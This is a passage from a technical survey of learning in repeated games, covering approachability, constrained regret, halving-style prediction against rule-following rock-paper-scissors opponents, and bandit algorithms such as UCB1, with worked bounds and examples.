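The last step uses the fact that two vectors of non-negative numbers that each sum to 1 are at most √2 apart. The squared length of G therefore grows by at most 2 per round, so after T rounds its length is at most √(2T). The average of the targets lies in K because K is convex, and the player's average is within √(2/T) of it. This bound is 0.045 after 1,000 rounds and 0.014 after 10,000. The player's random choices add a further error of order 1/√T to the actual counts.

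If the player is ahead of the targets on wins, the first entry of G is negative and the method penalizes winning. Bernstein and Shimkin correct this for goals that set no upper limit on a quantity by replacing negative entries with 0.

Katz proved in *Infinitely Repeatable Games* that a player who learns nothing about the opponent's moves can approach a closed set only if some fixed mixture keeps the expected vector inside it against every opponent. Observing the opponent lets a player approach sets that no fixed mixture can reach.

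### When the goal depends on the opponent

A fixed set K has to be reachable against the strongest opponent, so it is too low a goal against weak ones. Blackwell added the opponent's move to the vector, so that the average also contains the frequencies q of the opponent's moves. The goal can then depend on q and be higher when the opponent is weak.

The requirement for net payoff is that the average net payoff be at least BE(q), the Bayes envelope of the previous section. The best response to q always meets this requirement. The envelope is the maximum of linear functions of q, one for each action, so it is convex, and so is the set of acceptable pairs of payoff and q. By the theorem the set is approachable, which gives the familiar result that some strategy has external regret that grows more slowly than T.

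The same argument can fail when the goal concerns several counts. Return to the game of betting and passing, and suppose the player wants the most wins possible with losses in at most a third of all rounds, however long the match lasts. Against an opponent with known, fixed odds, the best results are these:

| Opponent plays right | Best plan | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| never | always bet | 1 | 0 | 0 |
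| 1/3 of the time | always bet | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 1/2 of the time | bet in 2/3 of rounds | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

If the odds were known to be fixed, a learner could estimate them and come close to each row. But a guarantee against every opponent must also cover one whose odds change. Suppose the opponent plays left and right equally often until the learner's losses fall to a third of the rounds. If they never do, the learner has exceeded the cap. If they do at round 600, the learner has about 200 losses and about 200 wins, since bets succeed half the time. The opponent then plays left for 300 rounds. Even if the learner wins them all, it finishes with about 500 wins, 200 ties and 200 losses.

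Over the 900 rounds the opponent has played right 300 times, a third of the total. Always betting would have won 600 rounds and lost 300, which the cap allows. The learner is 100 wins short, and its unused allowance of 100 losses can't make up for them. If it had bet more often in the first 600 rounds, it would have exceeded the cap at that point, and it could not have known that easier rounds were coming. By repeating the pattern with ever longer phases, the opponent can bring the learner back to a shortfall of about one ninth of all rounds, so the shortfall grows linearly with T.

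Mannor, Tsitsiklis and Yu (2009), in *Online Learning with Sample Path Constraints*, proved that this kind of failure occurs in general when a player maximises an average reward under a cap on an average penalty. In their example, one row always gives a reward of 1 but breaks the cap if the player uses it too often against the opponent's second column. The opponent plays that column until the player has used the row in at most three quarters of all rounds so far, then plays the other column for as many rounds as have already been played. At the end of each cycle, the best average reward in hindsight is 1, and the player's is at most 7/8.

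They also found that a player can still guarantee the convex hull of the original goal, which is the highest convex function of q that never exceeds that goal. With a single cap, no strategy can guarantee more. In the betting game at q = 1/3, the original goal is to win 2/3 of rounds, while the convex hull is 5/9, which matches the 500 wins out of 900 in the example. The hull is lower because the opponent can produce a frequency of 1/3 by combining a stretch at 1/2 with a stretch at 0, and the player must be prepared for either.

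Mannor, Perchet and Stoltz (2014), in *Approachability in Unknown Games*, extended this to players who do not know the payoff matrix and see only the vector they receive in each round. They proved that the best result in hindsight is again not achievable in general, but its convex relaxation always is. But the relaxation can be too weak a goal. In two of their examples, including one about keeping the larger of two average costs low, a player does better by playing one well-chosen mixture in every round. They therefore propose stricter goals, which a player can reach by running an ordinary regret-minimising algorithm in blocks of rounds.

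Opponents may also know the learner's algorithm and pursue their own aims. *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider, 2025) describes an algorithm by its menu, the set of all long-run outcomes that an opponent can bring about against it. Each outcome records how often every pair of moves occurs, so it determines the wins, ties and losses. Every opponent picks the outcome it likes best from the whole menu, so the learner can't reserve a good result for one opponent if that opponent prefers an outcome meant for another.

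Arunachaleswaran and his co-authors show that it is NP-hard to decide whether one algorithm can hold each of several types of opponent to a payoff set for that type, so no known method solves all large cases quickly. But if the algorithm must also have low external regret, they can find the best one in polynomial time.

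## Beating an opponent who follows a fixed rule

An opponent who can pick the outcome it likes best from a menu is hard to exploit. Blum and Dutz instead study opponents who know the payoff matrix but each follow a fixed, deterministic rule. These rules are modelled on biases that behavioural economists have found in people, such as expecting whatever seems overdue.

The game is symmetric, every round ends in a win, a tie or a loss, and every action beats at least one other and loses to at least one other. With three actions, each must beat one of the other two and lose to the remaining one, so the only possible games are rock-paper-scissors and its mirror image, in which rock beats paper, paper beats scissors and scissors beats rock. With more actions, the number of possible payoff matrices grows very quickly.

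The player knows the opponent's rule but not the payoff matrix, and sees only the opponent's moves. When the rule allows several moves, the opponent picks the one that comes first in a fixed order of preference, which the player doesn't know either.

Every action can be beaten, so a player with full information would win every round. V therefore equals T, and every tie or loss is a shortfall. By the earlier conversion, a total of M ties and losses gives a regret in net payoff of between M and 2M. To keep M small, the player must predict the opponent's next move and know what beats it.

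### Predicting the next move

Call a pair of one possible matrix and one possible preference order a hypothesis. Given the opponent's habit and the history of play, each hypothesis implies a definite next move. The player keeps a list of hypotheses and does the following in every round:

1. Work out the move that each hypothesis on the list implies.
2. Predict the move that the largest number of hypotheses imply.
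3. After seeing the real move, cross out every hypothesis that implied a different one.

Each wrong prediction removes at least half of the remaining hypotheses. With two possible moves, this is because the losing side of the vote had at most half of them. With three or more, the predicted move may have had much less than half of the votes, but the bound still holds because the move actually played had no more votes than the predicted one, and only the hypotheses that implied it survive. Suppose 100 hypotheses remain, of which 40 imply rock, 35 paper and 25 scissors. The player predicts rock, and the opponent plays paper. The player crosses out the 40 that implied rock and the 25 that implied scissors, leaving 35.

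In general, suppose N hypotheses remain. Let v(x) be the number that imply move x, and let a be the predicted move. If the opponent plays another move b, exactly v(b) hypotheses survive. The predicted move had the most votes, so v(b) ≤ v(a). Since v(a) + v(b) ≤ N, v(b) is at most N/2. *PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (Hanneke, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) proves the same fact, stated for a plurality vote with one correct answer, which can be wrong only if at least half of the votes are wrong.

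In the halving algorithm, the player keeps a list of hypotheses about the opponent's rule and predicts the move that the largest number of them imply. After seeing the opponent's move, the player crosses out every hypothesis that implied a different one, so each wrong prediction leaves at most half the list. The true hypothesis always implies the right move, so it is never crossed out. If the list starts with H hypotheses and the player makes M wrong predictions, then 1 ≤ H/2ᴹ, so M ≤ log₂ H. Littlestone (1988), in *Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound*, gave the proof for questions with two possible answers and traced the idea to earlier work by Barzdin and Freivald, Mitchell, and Angluin.

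For three actions there are 6 preference orders, and the bound depends on which matrices the player puts on the list:

| Matrices on the list | Number | With 6 orders each | Most wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every 3×3 table of 1, 0 and −1 | 19,683 | 118,098 | 16 |
| Symmetric games only | 27 | 162 | 7 |
| Symmetric games that meet Blum and Dutz's conditions | 2 | 12 | 3 |

For n actions, Blum and Dutz count 3^(n²) matrices and n! orders, which gives a bound of order n² errors. Symmetry fixes the diagonal and half of the remaining entries, leaving n(n−1)/2 to choose.

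The vote in halving lowers the worst-case number of errors. Sutherland and Hu (2025), in *Online Learning*, compare halving with a simpler method that follows any one hypothesis that still fits the record. A wrong prediction is guaranteed to eliminate only that hypothesis, so the simpler method can make up to H − 1 errors, or 161 with the 162 symmetric hypotheses.

The bound holds whatever the player does, because the vote takes the player's own past moves into account. It limits the number of errors but not when they happen. As Littlestone points out, an adversary can present a familiar case any number of times before an unfamiliar one, so an error may come very late. The halving algorithm is also slow. With ten actions, symmetric games and preference orders together give about 10²⁸ hypotheses, so at most 93 predictions can be wrong, but no computer could count that many votes.

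### Why correct predictions are not enough

The earlier six-action example, in which the player predicts every move and never wins, shows how a wrong matrix can go uncorrected. The actions are rock, paper, scissors, rock′, paper′ and scissors′, and the usual rules apply within each set of three. The opponent plays a best response to the player's previous move, breaking ties in the order just given.

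The player works with a wrong matrix that differs from the true one for only three pairs of actions. These are the payoffs of the first set against the second, with the player's mistaken beliefs in brackets:

| | rock′ | paper′ | scissors′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **rock** | 1 | 0 | 0 (−1) |
| **paper** | 1 (−1) | 1 | 0 |
| **scissors** | 0 | 1 (−1) | 1 |

The match then goes as follows:

| Round | Opponent | Player | Player expects | Result |
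|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | rock | scissors′ | win | tie |
| 2 | scissors | paper′ | win | loss |
| 3 | paper | rock′ | win | loss |
| 4 | rock | scissors′ | win | tie |

After round 3 the pattern repeats forever, and nothing the opponent does contradicts the player's matrix. When the opponent answers scissors′ with scissors, the player can infer that scissors beats scissors′ and that rock and paper, which come earlier in the order, do not. The opponent's choice is the same whether rock ties with scissors′ or loses to it. Likewise, paper is the first action in the order that beats paper′, so the opponent never considers how scissors would do. Rock is the first that beats rock′, so the true result of paper against rock′ never affects the opponent's choice.

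Voting doesn't help, because the player makes no wrong predictions and so has no reason to rule anything out. Blum and Dutz add that larger games of the same design can make the player lose an arbitrarily large share of rounds, since only the opponent's first action needs to produce a tie.

### Drawing out the best replies

A player who doesn't know the opponent's rule has to use some rounds to test how the opponent responds. Which moves to use for this depends on the rule.

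**The myopic best responder** is the opponent of the six-action example, who starts with the first action in its order. The player uses actions 1 to n in turn, then any action in round n + 1. In each round from 2 to n + 1, the opponent's move beats the player's previous action, so after n + 1 rounds the player has recorded a reply to every action. The opponent always replies to the same action in the same way, so the player can also use this record to predict its moves. From round n + 2 onwards, the player looks up the opponent's reply to the player's last action and plays the action that the record shows beats it. The player wins all of these rounds, and so fails to win at most n + 1 rounds.

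In the six-action game, this player would have found the true best replies in seven rounds.

**The gambler's fallacy** is the belief that an outcome which has come up less often than expected is due. This opponent plays a best response to the action the player has used least. The player can beat it while learning only two replies:

1. In rounds 1 to n, play every action once. Before round n only the last action, a, remains unused, so the opponent's move in that round, b, beats a.
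2. In rounds n + 1 to 2n, play every action once more, leaving b until the end. Before round 2n the player has used b once and everything else twice, so the opponent's move, c, beats b.
3. In rounds 2n + 1 to 3n − 1, play every action except a.
4. From round 3n on, always play c.

After the third step, the player has used a twice and every other action three times, so the opponent expects a and plays b, which loses to c. Since b beats a, c is a different action from a. Playing c therefore leaves a as the least used action, and the opponent keeps playing b for the rest of the match. In rock-paper-scissors, if the first round of actions ends in scissors, the opponent eventually plays only rock and the player only paper. The player wins all but at most 3n − 1 rounds.

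**Win-stay, lose-shift** means repeating a move after a win and switching to the next one in a fixed order after a loss. Blum and Dutz cite an experiment by Wang, Xu and Zhou in which rock-paper-scissors players tended to do something similar. To beat a win-stay, lose-shift opponent, a player has to learn the order of the opponent's moves and what beats each one. How hard this is depends on what the opponent does after a tie.

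If the opponent stays after a tie, it switches only when it has lost. The player tries its actions one after another until the opponent switches, and the last action tried must beat the move the opponent gave up. Each of the opponent's n actions loses to at least one of the player's actions, so the player goes at most n − 1 rounds without a win against each, or n(n − 1) in one pass through the opponent's whole order.

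The player still has to find the opponent's current place in the order. To do this, the player repeats a single action until the opponent makes the same move twice in a row. The opponent switches only when it loses, so the player fails to win only in those last two rounds. The opponent then makes the same move a third time, and the player beats it. After that, the opponent loses every round and moves one step along its order each time, as predicted. In total, the player fails to win at most n² − n + 2 rounds.

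If the opponent shifts after a tie, a shift no longer proves that it lost, so the player has to rely on repeats, which happen only after the opponent wins. The opponent's current action ties with itself and loses to at least one other, so it beats at most n − 2 actions. The player can therefore force a shift within n − 1 rounds by trying different actions in turn. After at most (n − 1)² rounds, the player has seen n − 1 of the opponent's actions in order and can place the last one by elimination.

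Next the player holds each action a in turn until the opponent repeats a move or has gone through all n of its actions. A repeated move must beat a. If the opponent goes through all its actions without a repeat, the first n − 1 failed to beat a, so the last one does. This takes at most n rounds for each action, or n² in total. The opponent's final move in this stage was a win, so the player can expect the opponent to repeat it. The player beats that move, then uses the opponent's order to predict and beat each later one. The player fails to win at most (n − 1)² + n² = 2n² − 2n + 1 rounds.

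### Opponents who keep score

A *follow-the-leader* opponent plays whichever action would have earned it the most against all of the player's past moves. This is sensible if the opponent believes that the player draws every move from the same probability distribution. The player can still get the opponent to play its best reply to each of the player's actions, but doing so takes longer as the history grows.

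Suppose s rounds have already passed when the player starts repeating action a. An action x that beats a might have lost all s earlier rounds, and an action y that doesn't beat a might have won them all. After k repetitions, x has a score of at least k − s, while y has at most s. So x must be ahead once k − s > s, which means 2s + 1 repetitions are enough to make certain that the opponent's next move beats a. The first action needs 1 repetition, the second 3, and the i-th 3ⁱ⁻¹. For n actions, the whole stage takes (3ⁿ + 1)/2 rounds, including one extra round to see the opponent's reply to the last action.

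The player now knows what beats every action but must still predict the opponent's moves, which depend on close comparisons of total scores. Halving would work, but Blum and Dutz use a faster method. If the player has used action j on c(j) occasions, the score of the opponent's action i is the sum over j of c(j)·m(i,j), where m(i,j) is the unknown payoff of i against j. When the player predicts i and the opponent plays k instead, the player learns that

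Σⱼ c(j)·m(k,j) > Σⱼ c(j)·m(i,j).

Each wrong prediction gives the player a linear inequality in the n² unknown payoffs. The ellipsoid algorithm, a standard method for solving systems of such inequalities, keeps an ellipsoid that contains every matrix still possible and uses its centre as the current guess. The centre violates the new inequality, so the player cuts the ellipsoid in two through its centre and draws a smaller one around the half that remains. This version of halving reduces a volume, so the player doesn't have to list any hypotheses.

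To make every inequality strict, Blum and Dutz assume tiny bonuses for actions that come earlier in the opponent's order. These bonuses must shrink as the match length T grows, so the bound depends on T. The number of wrong predictions is of order n⁴ log(nT), and the total number of non-wins is of order 3ⁿ + n⁴ log(nT).

The ellipsoid bound is logarithmic, but its constants matter in a short match. With three actions and 1,000 rounds, the standard estimate of how fast the ellipsoids shrink allows nearly 1,800 wrong predictions, more than there are rounds. Halving needs only 162 hypotheses in this case and makes at most 7 wrong predictions. A player who combines the 14 learning rounds with halving wins all but at most 21 rounds, however long the match lasts.

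Some opponents count only the last m rounds. If the player repeats an action m times, the opponent counts only that action, and its next move has to beat it. The learning stage shrinks to nm + 1 rounds, and the bound becomes order nm + n⁴ log(nm), with no dependence on T. A shorter memory makes the opponent easier to beat, unless m is 0, in which case the opponent always plays the same action and the player learns nothing.

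Blum and Dutz also treat an opponent who plays whichever of its actions has the highest average payoff so far, starting from an average of 0 for each. The opponent leaves each of its first n − 1 actions as soon as that action's average turns negative. The player tries each action against the opponent's current one, doubling the number of repetitions each time (1, 2, 4 and so on), so that whichever action beats it drives its average below zero. The player's action just before the switch is a best reply to the action the opponent abandoned. Making the opponent leave its last action takes more repetitions, because all the other averages are already negative. The learning stage lasts at most (n − 1)(2ⁿ − 1) + 4ⁿ⁻¹ rounds.

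The table gives the greatest number of rounds each opponent can keep the player from winning. Where the player needs separate predictions, the second number is the halving bound for symmetric games:

| Opponent | General bound | 3 actions | 10 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic best responder | n + 1 | 4 | 11 |
| Gambler's fallacy | 3n − 1 | 8 | 29 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift, stays after a tie | n² − n + 2 | 8 | 92 |
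| Win-stay, lose-shift, shifts after a tie | 2n² − 2n + 1 | 13 | 181 |
| Follow-the-leader, 10-round memory | 10n + 1, plus prediction errors | 31 + 7 | 101 + 93 |
| Follow-the-leader, full memory | (3ⁿ + 1)/2, plus prediction errors | 14 + 7 | 29,525 + 93 |
| Highest average payoff | (n − 1)(2ⁿ − 1) + 4ⁿ⁻¹, plus prediction errors | 30 + 7 | 271,351 + 93 |

For three actions, these counts are higher than necessary. A player who knows one best reply can work out which of the two possible matrices applies, and so can beat the myopic best responder from round 3 instead of round 5. With ten actions, the bounds for the last two opponents matter only in very long matches.

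All of these results assume that the opponent never deviates from its rule. A single deviation can make the player eliminate the true hypothesis or record a wrong best reply, so playing against a noisy opponent requires the statistical methods of the next section.

### When the player doesn't know the habit

The halving algorithm also works when the opponent's habit is unknown, if the player has a finite list of candidate habits. Each hypothesis consists of a habit, a matrix and an order, and a list of B habits adds only log₂ B to the bound on wrong predictions. With the seven opponents in the table and three actions, there are 7 × 162 = 1,134 hypotheses, so the algorithm makes at most 10 wrong predictions.

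Finding best replies is again harder than predicting. It's easy if, under every habit on the list, the opponent eventually plays a best response to an action the player keeps repeating. The player can then use the largest number of repetitions that any habit requires. If c repetitions are always enough, the learning stage takes at most cn + 1 rounds.

Several of the habits lack this property. For example, repeating an action does not affect the gambler's-fallacy opponent, which looks only at the action the player has used least. In such cases the player may be able to identify the habit first. Blum and Dutz show how to tell the two versions of win-stay, lose-shift apart within about n rounds. The player repeats one action until the opponent either plays the same action, which is a tie, or stays on a different one, which the player then copies to produce a tie. The opponent's response to the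 tie shows which version it follows.

### Two opponents nobody can learn to beat

Sometimes no such method exists. If an opponent always plays the same action and the player knows this, the player can predict every move from the second round on, but those moves contain no information about what beats them.

Swapping all the wins and losses in any matrix that meets the conditions gives another matrix that meets them. The opponent behaves identically in both games, and the player sees only the opponent's behavior, so the player behaves identically too. The player's net payoff in one game is therefore the negative of the net payoff in the other, and its expected value is 0 or less in at least one of them. An informed player would win all T rounds in either game, so the uninformed player's regret is at least T in that game. The player can keep the regret close to T by copying the opponent's move,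 which ties every round after the first.

Blum and Dutz state the result differently, saying that the player can't guarantee winning any rounds, which is too strong if taken literally. At least one of the n actions beats the opponent's move, so a player who cycles through all of them wins at least one round in every n. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who alternates between the two moves the opponent never makes wins half of the rounds and loses the other half. This player falls short of the best response by T/2 in wins but still by T in net payoff.

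The same thing can happen with two opponents who both react to every move, not only with an opponent who never reacts. Blum and Dutz pair the myopic best responder with a myopic *worst* responder, who always picks a move that loses to the player's previous one. If the player uses rock, the best responder in ordinary rock-paper-scissors answers with paper. The worst responder in the mirrored game does too, because paper loses to rock there.

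Neither opponent's moves depend on what the player does, and every reply that wins against one loses to the other. By the same argument as before, the player can't guarantee a positive average payoff. A player who knew which opponent they faced would win nearly every round.

In both cases the difficulty is that the player does not see the payoffs. Suppose the player also learned after each round whether it had won. For each remaining hypothesis, it could list one reply that would win the round if the hypothesis were true, then play the reply listed most often. With n actions, that reply is listed for at least 1/n of the hypotheses. If it fails to win, the player rules out all of them, leaving at most a fraction 1 − 1/n of the list. The number of non-wins is therefore at most n ln H, where H is the initial number of hypotheses and ln is the natural logarithm. With three actions, the constant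 opponent and 162 hypotheses, rounding the number of remaining hypotheses down after each non-win lowers the limit to 11. Adding both the best and the worst responder to the list, for 486 hypotheses in total, raises it to 14.

This is weaker than halving because the player removes only the hypotheses that supported the reply played. *Bandit-Feedback Online Multiclass Classification* (Filmus, Hanneke and colleagues, 2024) studies the general case of a learner who is told only whether each answer was right. If the learner doesn't randomise and there are k possible answers, the optimal number of mistakes is at most on the order of k log k times the optimal number for a learner who sees the correct answer every time, and this bound can be reached.

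### When wins differ in value

Everything so far depends on the fact that a win is the best possible result and is available in every round. The player never needs to sacrifice a round for the sake of a better position later, apart from the rounds spent learning. In other games, the best reply to the next move can be a poor long-run plan even when the player knows everything. Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues (2026), in *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games*, give an example with a follow-the-leader opponent. In the version below, each cell holds the player's payoff and then the opponent's:

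| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Down** | 1, slightly over 1 | 10, 0 |

The player always earns more from down than from up, so down is the best reply to both of the opponent's moves. But if the player always plays down, the opponent always plays left, and the player earns 1 per round. If the player alternates between up and down, the opponent alternates between left and right, because a single extra up in the record makes right look better. The player then earns 0 and 10 in alternate rounds, an average of 5 per round.

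The player can compute the best plan when the game is small. The opponent's move depends only on how often the player has used each action, so the player can build a table of the highest payoff obtainable for every set of counts, working up from one round to T. The player fills in each entry by comparing the possible last actions. With n actions, the table has at most about Tⁿ entries, or a billion for three actions and 1,000 rounds.

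Ahmadi and colleagues prove that, in general, it is NP-hard to get within any constant factor of the best total against follow-the-leader, even in zero-sum games. It is also NP-hard to get within Tᵅ of that total for any fixed α between 0 and 1. So even someone who knows the payoff matrix and the opponent's rule may be unable to compute the plan that reaches V.

Ahmadi and colleagues also consider a player who knows the payoffs and knows that the opponent follows one of F rules, each depending only on the last m rounds, but doesn't know which one. If the rules are deterministic, the player can test them against each other and find the right one within a number of rounds of order mF. If the rules are randomised, each test may need many repetitions, so the player instead treats each rule as an arm of a slot machine, where pulling the arm means playing the sequence that would work best against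 that rule. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and one action always gives both players 0, so that repeating it clears the opponent's memory, the player earns at least half of the best possible total over T rounds, minus a term of order √(FmT) + m.

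## Learning the best reply to an opponent with fixed odds

When an opponent chooses moves partly by chance, a single unexpected move no longer rules anything out, so the elimination methods of the previous section fail. The simplest random opponent has no memory and draws every move from the same probabilities q, which the player doesn't know and can't influence.

Since no move affects a later one, the best plan is to repeat the best response to q, which gives V = T · maxₐ u(a,q). For the 0.4/0.3/0.3 opponent of the earlier sections, the best response is paper and V is 0.1T. Even a player who always chooses paper fails to win 60 percent of rounds on average, so no player can guarantee a small number of non-wins. The player can only limit how often it picks the wrong action.

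The gap g(a) of an action is the best action's expected payoff minus that of a. Against this opponent the gap is 0.1 for rock and 0.2 for scissors. If N(a) is the number of rounds in which the player uses a, then

V − (the player's expected total payoff) = Σₐ g(a) · E[N(a)].

Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, calls this quantity pseudo-regret. It leaves out the effect of luck on the actual totals, which is of order √T and much larger than the bounds below.

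### A known matrix and visible moves

A player who knows the payoff matrix and sees the opponent's moves can treat the frequencies of past moves as the true odds and play the best reply to them. This reply is wrong only while the frequencies differ enough from the true odds to change which reply is best.

Hoeffding's inequality limits how long that lasts. If t independent random numbers have the same mean and each lies in an interval of width w, the chance that their average exceeds the mean by ε or more is at most exp(−2tε²/w²).

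To apply it, compare an inferior action a with the best action a\*. For each past move b, let X = u(a,b) − u(a\*,b), the amount by which a would have done better. X lies between −2 and 2, so w = 4, and its mean is −g. The player can prefer a after t rounds only if the average of X is at least 0, which is g above the mean. The chance of this is at most

exp(−2tg²/16) = exp(−tg²/8).

Adding these chances over all rounds, starting with t = 0, gives a geometric series whose sum is at most 1 + 8/g². The player therefore uses a in at most 1 + 8/g² rounds on average and loses g each time, so the total regret from a is at most g + 8/g. This bound does not depend on T, so it holds however long the match lasts.

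Against the 0.4/0.3/0.3 opponent, rock adds about 80 to the bound on the player's expected shortfall and scissors adds about 40, for a total of 120. At an expected gain of 0.1 per round, the player needs 1,200 rounds to make up that amount. After 10,000 rounds, the player's expected net payoff is at least 880, compared with 1,000 for an informed player.

The true shortfall is much smaller. In rock-paper-scissors, X covers an interval of width 3 rather than 4, which lowers the bound to 4.5/g per action, or 67.5 in total. A normal approximation with the actual variance of X gives an expected shortfall of at most about 15.

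A small gap is harder to deal with than a large one, because telling two actions apart takes on the order of 1/g² rounds. Each mistake loses g, so the total loss is of order 1/g. But the player can't lose more than gT in T rounds, so the shortfall is largest when gT = 8/g, where it equals √(8T), or 89 after 1,000 rounds. Bounds of order √T hold even at this gap. Slivkins makes the same point about lower bounds, since a worst-case limit of order √T leaves open much lower regret in most games.

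Adding up 8/g over many actions overstates the regret, because the player can make only one mistake per round. If all n − 1 inferior actions have the same gap, the chance that any of them looks best after t rounds is at most (n − 1)exp(−tg²/8), and never more than 1. Multiplying this by g and summing over rounds gives a regret bound of about 8(1 + ln(n − 1))/g. With 100 actions and a gap of 0.1, that is about 450, compared with 7,920 from adding up 8/g for each inferior action. Mourtada and Gaïffas (2018), in *On the optimality of the Hedge algorithm in the stochastic regime*, prove that no algorithm can improve on the order (ln n)/g.

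They also show that the player can reach this order without assuming that the odds are fixed. Hedge gives each action a probability that shrinks exponentially with its accumulated losses, at a speed called the learning rate. If the rate falls like 1/√t, Hedge's regret stays below a constant against fixed odds and is of order √T against any sequence of moves. If the player instead sets one constant rate for a match of known length, regret grows like √T even against fixed odds. Playing the best reply to the observed frequencies has no such guarantee against arbitrary moves, because it is deterministic, and Blum and Mansour show how to defeat deterministic rules of this kind.

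### Only the player's own payoffs

If the player has only bandit feedback, the actions are three unmarked buttons again. Always choosing the button with the best average so far can fail permanently, even though each button's mean payoff is constant. Against the 0.4/0.3/0.3 opponent, paper loses its first trial 30 percent of the time, which leaves its average at −1. If either of the other buttons doesn't lose its first trial, that button's average stays above −1 and the player never presses paper again. This happens in about 26 percent of matches, so the expected shortfall grows linearly with T.

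Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, point out that pressing a random button in a fixed share of rounds also causes linear regret, since the player never stops paying for it. Their UCB1 rule explores only where there is still doubt. After trying each button once, the player presses the one with the highest upper confidence bound, its average payoff plus a bonus for uncertainty. With Seldin's choice of constant, scaled to payoffs from −1 to 1, the score in round t of a button pressed n times is

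average payoff + √(6 ln t / n).

A button's bonus shrinks as the player presses it and grows slowly while the player ignores it. So the player presses a button either because its average payoff is high or because they know too little about it. If the averages equal their true values, after 1,000 rounds the player has pressed paper about 530 times, rock 290 and scissors 180, and all three scores are close to 0.38. The shortfall is about 65, compared with 100 for a player who mixes in equal thirds.

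The proof of the regret bound has three steps:

1. By Hoeffding's inequality with w = 2, the average of n payoffs misses its mean by the full bonus, in a given direction, with probability at most t⁻³. The number n may be anything up to t, so the player allows for every value, which raises the probability to t⁻². Over all rounds this adds up to at most π²/6, or about 1.6 expected failures.
2. If the estimates hold, the best button's score is above its true mean, and an inferior button's score is at most its own mean plus twice its bonus. The player can then choose the inferior button only while 2√(6 ln t / n) ≥ g, which means n ≤ 24 ln t / g².
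3. The expected number of presses is therefore at most 24 ln T / g² plus a constant of about 4.3, and the regret from that button is at most 24 ln T / g + 4.3g.

For the 0.4/0.3/0.3 opponent this comes to about 360 ln T. The guaranteed payoff exceeds the 0 earned by blind mixing only after about 38,000 rounds. The bound is loose, as the figure of 65 suggests, but it also covers much less regular opponents. Auer and colleagues note that the payoffs of different buttons may depend on each other, as they do in a game where one opposing move determines them all.

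They also tested several rules in seven simulated problems with 2 or 10 buttons, averaging 100 runs of 100,000 rounds. A version of UCB1 that adjusts the bonus to the observed variance did substantially better than the original in nearly every problem, though they could not prove a bound for it. Random exploration at a rate falling like 1/t usually did best when tuned to the problem, but its performance deteriorated quickly when poorly tuned.

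### Why the logarithm is unavoidable

Lai and Robbins proved in 1985 that regret of order ln T is the best any consistent rule can achieve here. *On Lai's Upper Confidence Bound in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) defines a consistent rule as one whose regret grows more slowly than any positive power of T. The 1985 paper also introduced upper confidence bounds.

The idea is to compare two games. In the real one, rock's mean payoff is 0 and paper's is 0.1. In the other, rock wins slightly more often, so its mean payoff is just above 0.1, and everything else is the same. A consistent player must end up playing paper in the first game and rock in the second, but can tell the games apart only by playing rock.

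Let D be the average evidence from one press, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the mean logarithm of the ratio of a result's probabilities in the two games. After n presses, a record typical of the real game has a probability of roughly exp(−nD) in the other game. If n is well below ln T / D, this probability is much larger than 1/T. In the other game, the player would then too often neglect rock for most of the match, and its regret would grow like a power of T. A consistent player must therefore press rock at least about ln T / D times.

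For small gaps, D is close to g²/(2s²), where s² is the variance of the button's payoff, so the minimum regret from each inferior button is about 2s² ln T / g. Without ties, s² is close to 1 and the minimum is about 2 ln T / g, which agrees with the formula in Zimmert and Seldin (2018), *Tsallis-INF*. For the 0.4/0.3/0.3 opponent, the variances are 0.6 for rock and 0.69 for scissors, so the minimum total regret is about 19 ln T. These bounds apply to a player who must allow for any mix of wins, ties and losses from each button.

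UCB1's guarantee of 360 ln T grows at the right rate, but its constant is about 19 times too large. UCB2, a more complicated rule by Auer and colleagues, brings the constant as close as desired to 2/g per button, or 30 in total here, but its guarantee has a larger term that doesn't depend on T.

### Seeing the move as well

The logarithm disappears if the player also sees the opponent's move and the payoffs carry no noise. Each round then shows the exact payoff in one cell of the matrix, and the opponent's move improves the estimate of q whichever button the player pressed. Pressing one button until all three opposing moves have appeared takes about 5.6 rounds on average at odds of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. Doing this for all three buttons takes about 17 rounds and adds about 1.7 to the regret. From then on the player knows the matrix and can play the best reply to the observed frequencies of the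 opponent's moves.

If one of the opponent's moves is very rare, waiting for it would take too long. The player can instead count every unseen cell as a win when comparing buttons. Unseen cells then lead the player to press a button only while they are likely enough to affect the comparison, so each such press has a fair chance of revealing one. There are finitely many cells, so the total loss relative to the best response still doesn't grow with T.

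When payoffs are noisy, observing a cell of the payoff matrix once is not enough to learn its average payoff, so the argument of Lai and Robbins applies again. The player knows how often the opponent makes each move but still has to play an inferior action to learn its average payoff.

| What the player has | Bound on the shortfall, 0.4/0.3/0.3 opponent | Rounds to earn it back |
|---|---|---|
| The matrix and the opponent's moves | 120 | 1,200 |
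| Its own payoffs, without noise, and the opponent's moves | 122 | 1,220 |
| Its own payoffs only | 360 ln T | about 38,000 |

### A noisy best responder and no payoffs

A player who doesn't know the payoff matrix and sees no payoffs can learn no more about the matrix from an opponent with fixed odds than from one who always makes the same move. An opponent who tries to win reveals more, even if it often makes mistakes. In rock-paper-scissors, a short calculation answers the question that Blum and Dutz left open for one such opponent.

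The player doesn't know whether the usual rules apply or their mirror image, and sees only the opponent's moves. The opponent plays at random in the first round. After that, with probability 1 − e it plays the best response to the player's last move, and otherwise it picks one of the three moves at random. When e = 0, this is the deterministic myopic best responder of the previous section.

An informed player, who knows the rules, plays the move that beats the expected reply. This move wins whenever the opponent best-responds. When the opponent picks at random, a win, a tie and a loss are equally likely, so the expected payoff is 0. The overall expected payoff is therefore 1 − e per round, whatever the previous move was. No plan can do better, so V is (1 − e)(T − 1).

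Suppose the usual rules apply, but the player believes they are mirrored and has just played rock. It expects scissors and answers with paper, which beats scissors in the mirrored game. The opponent usually plays paper too, and the round is a tie. If the opponent picks at random, paper is equally likely to win, tie or lose. The expected payoff is therefore 0, which is 1 − e less than with a correct guess.

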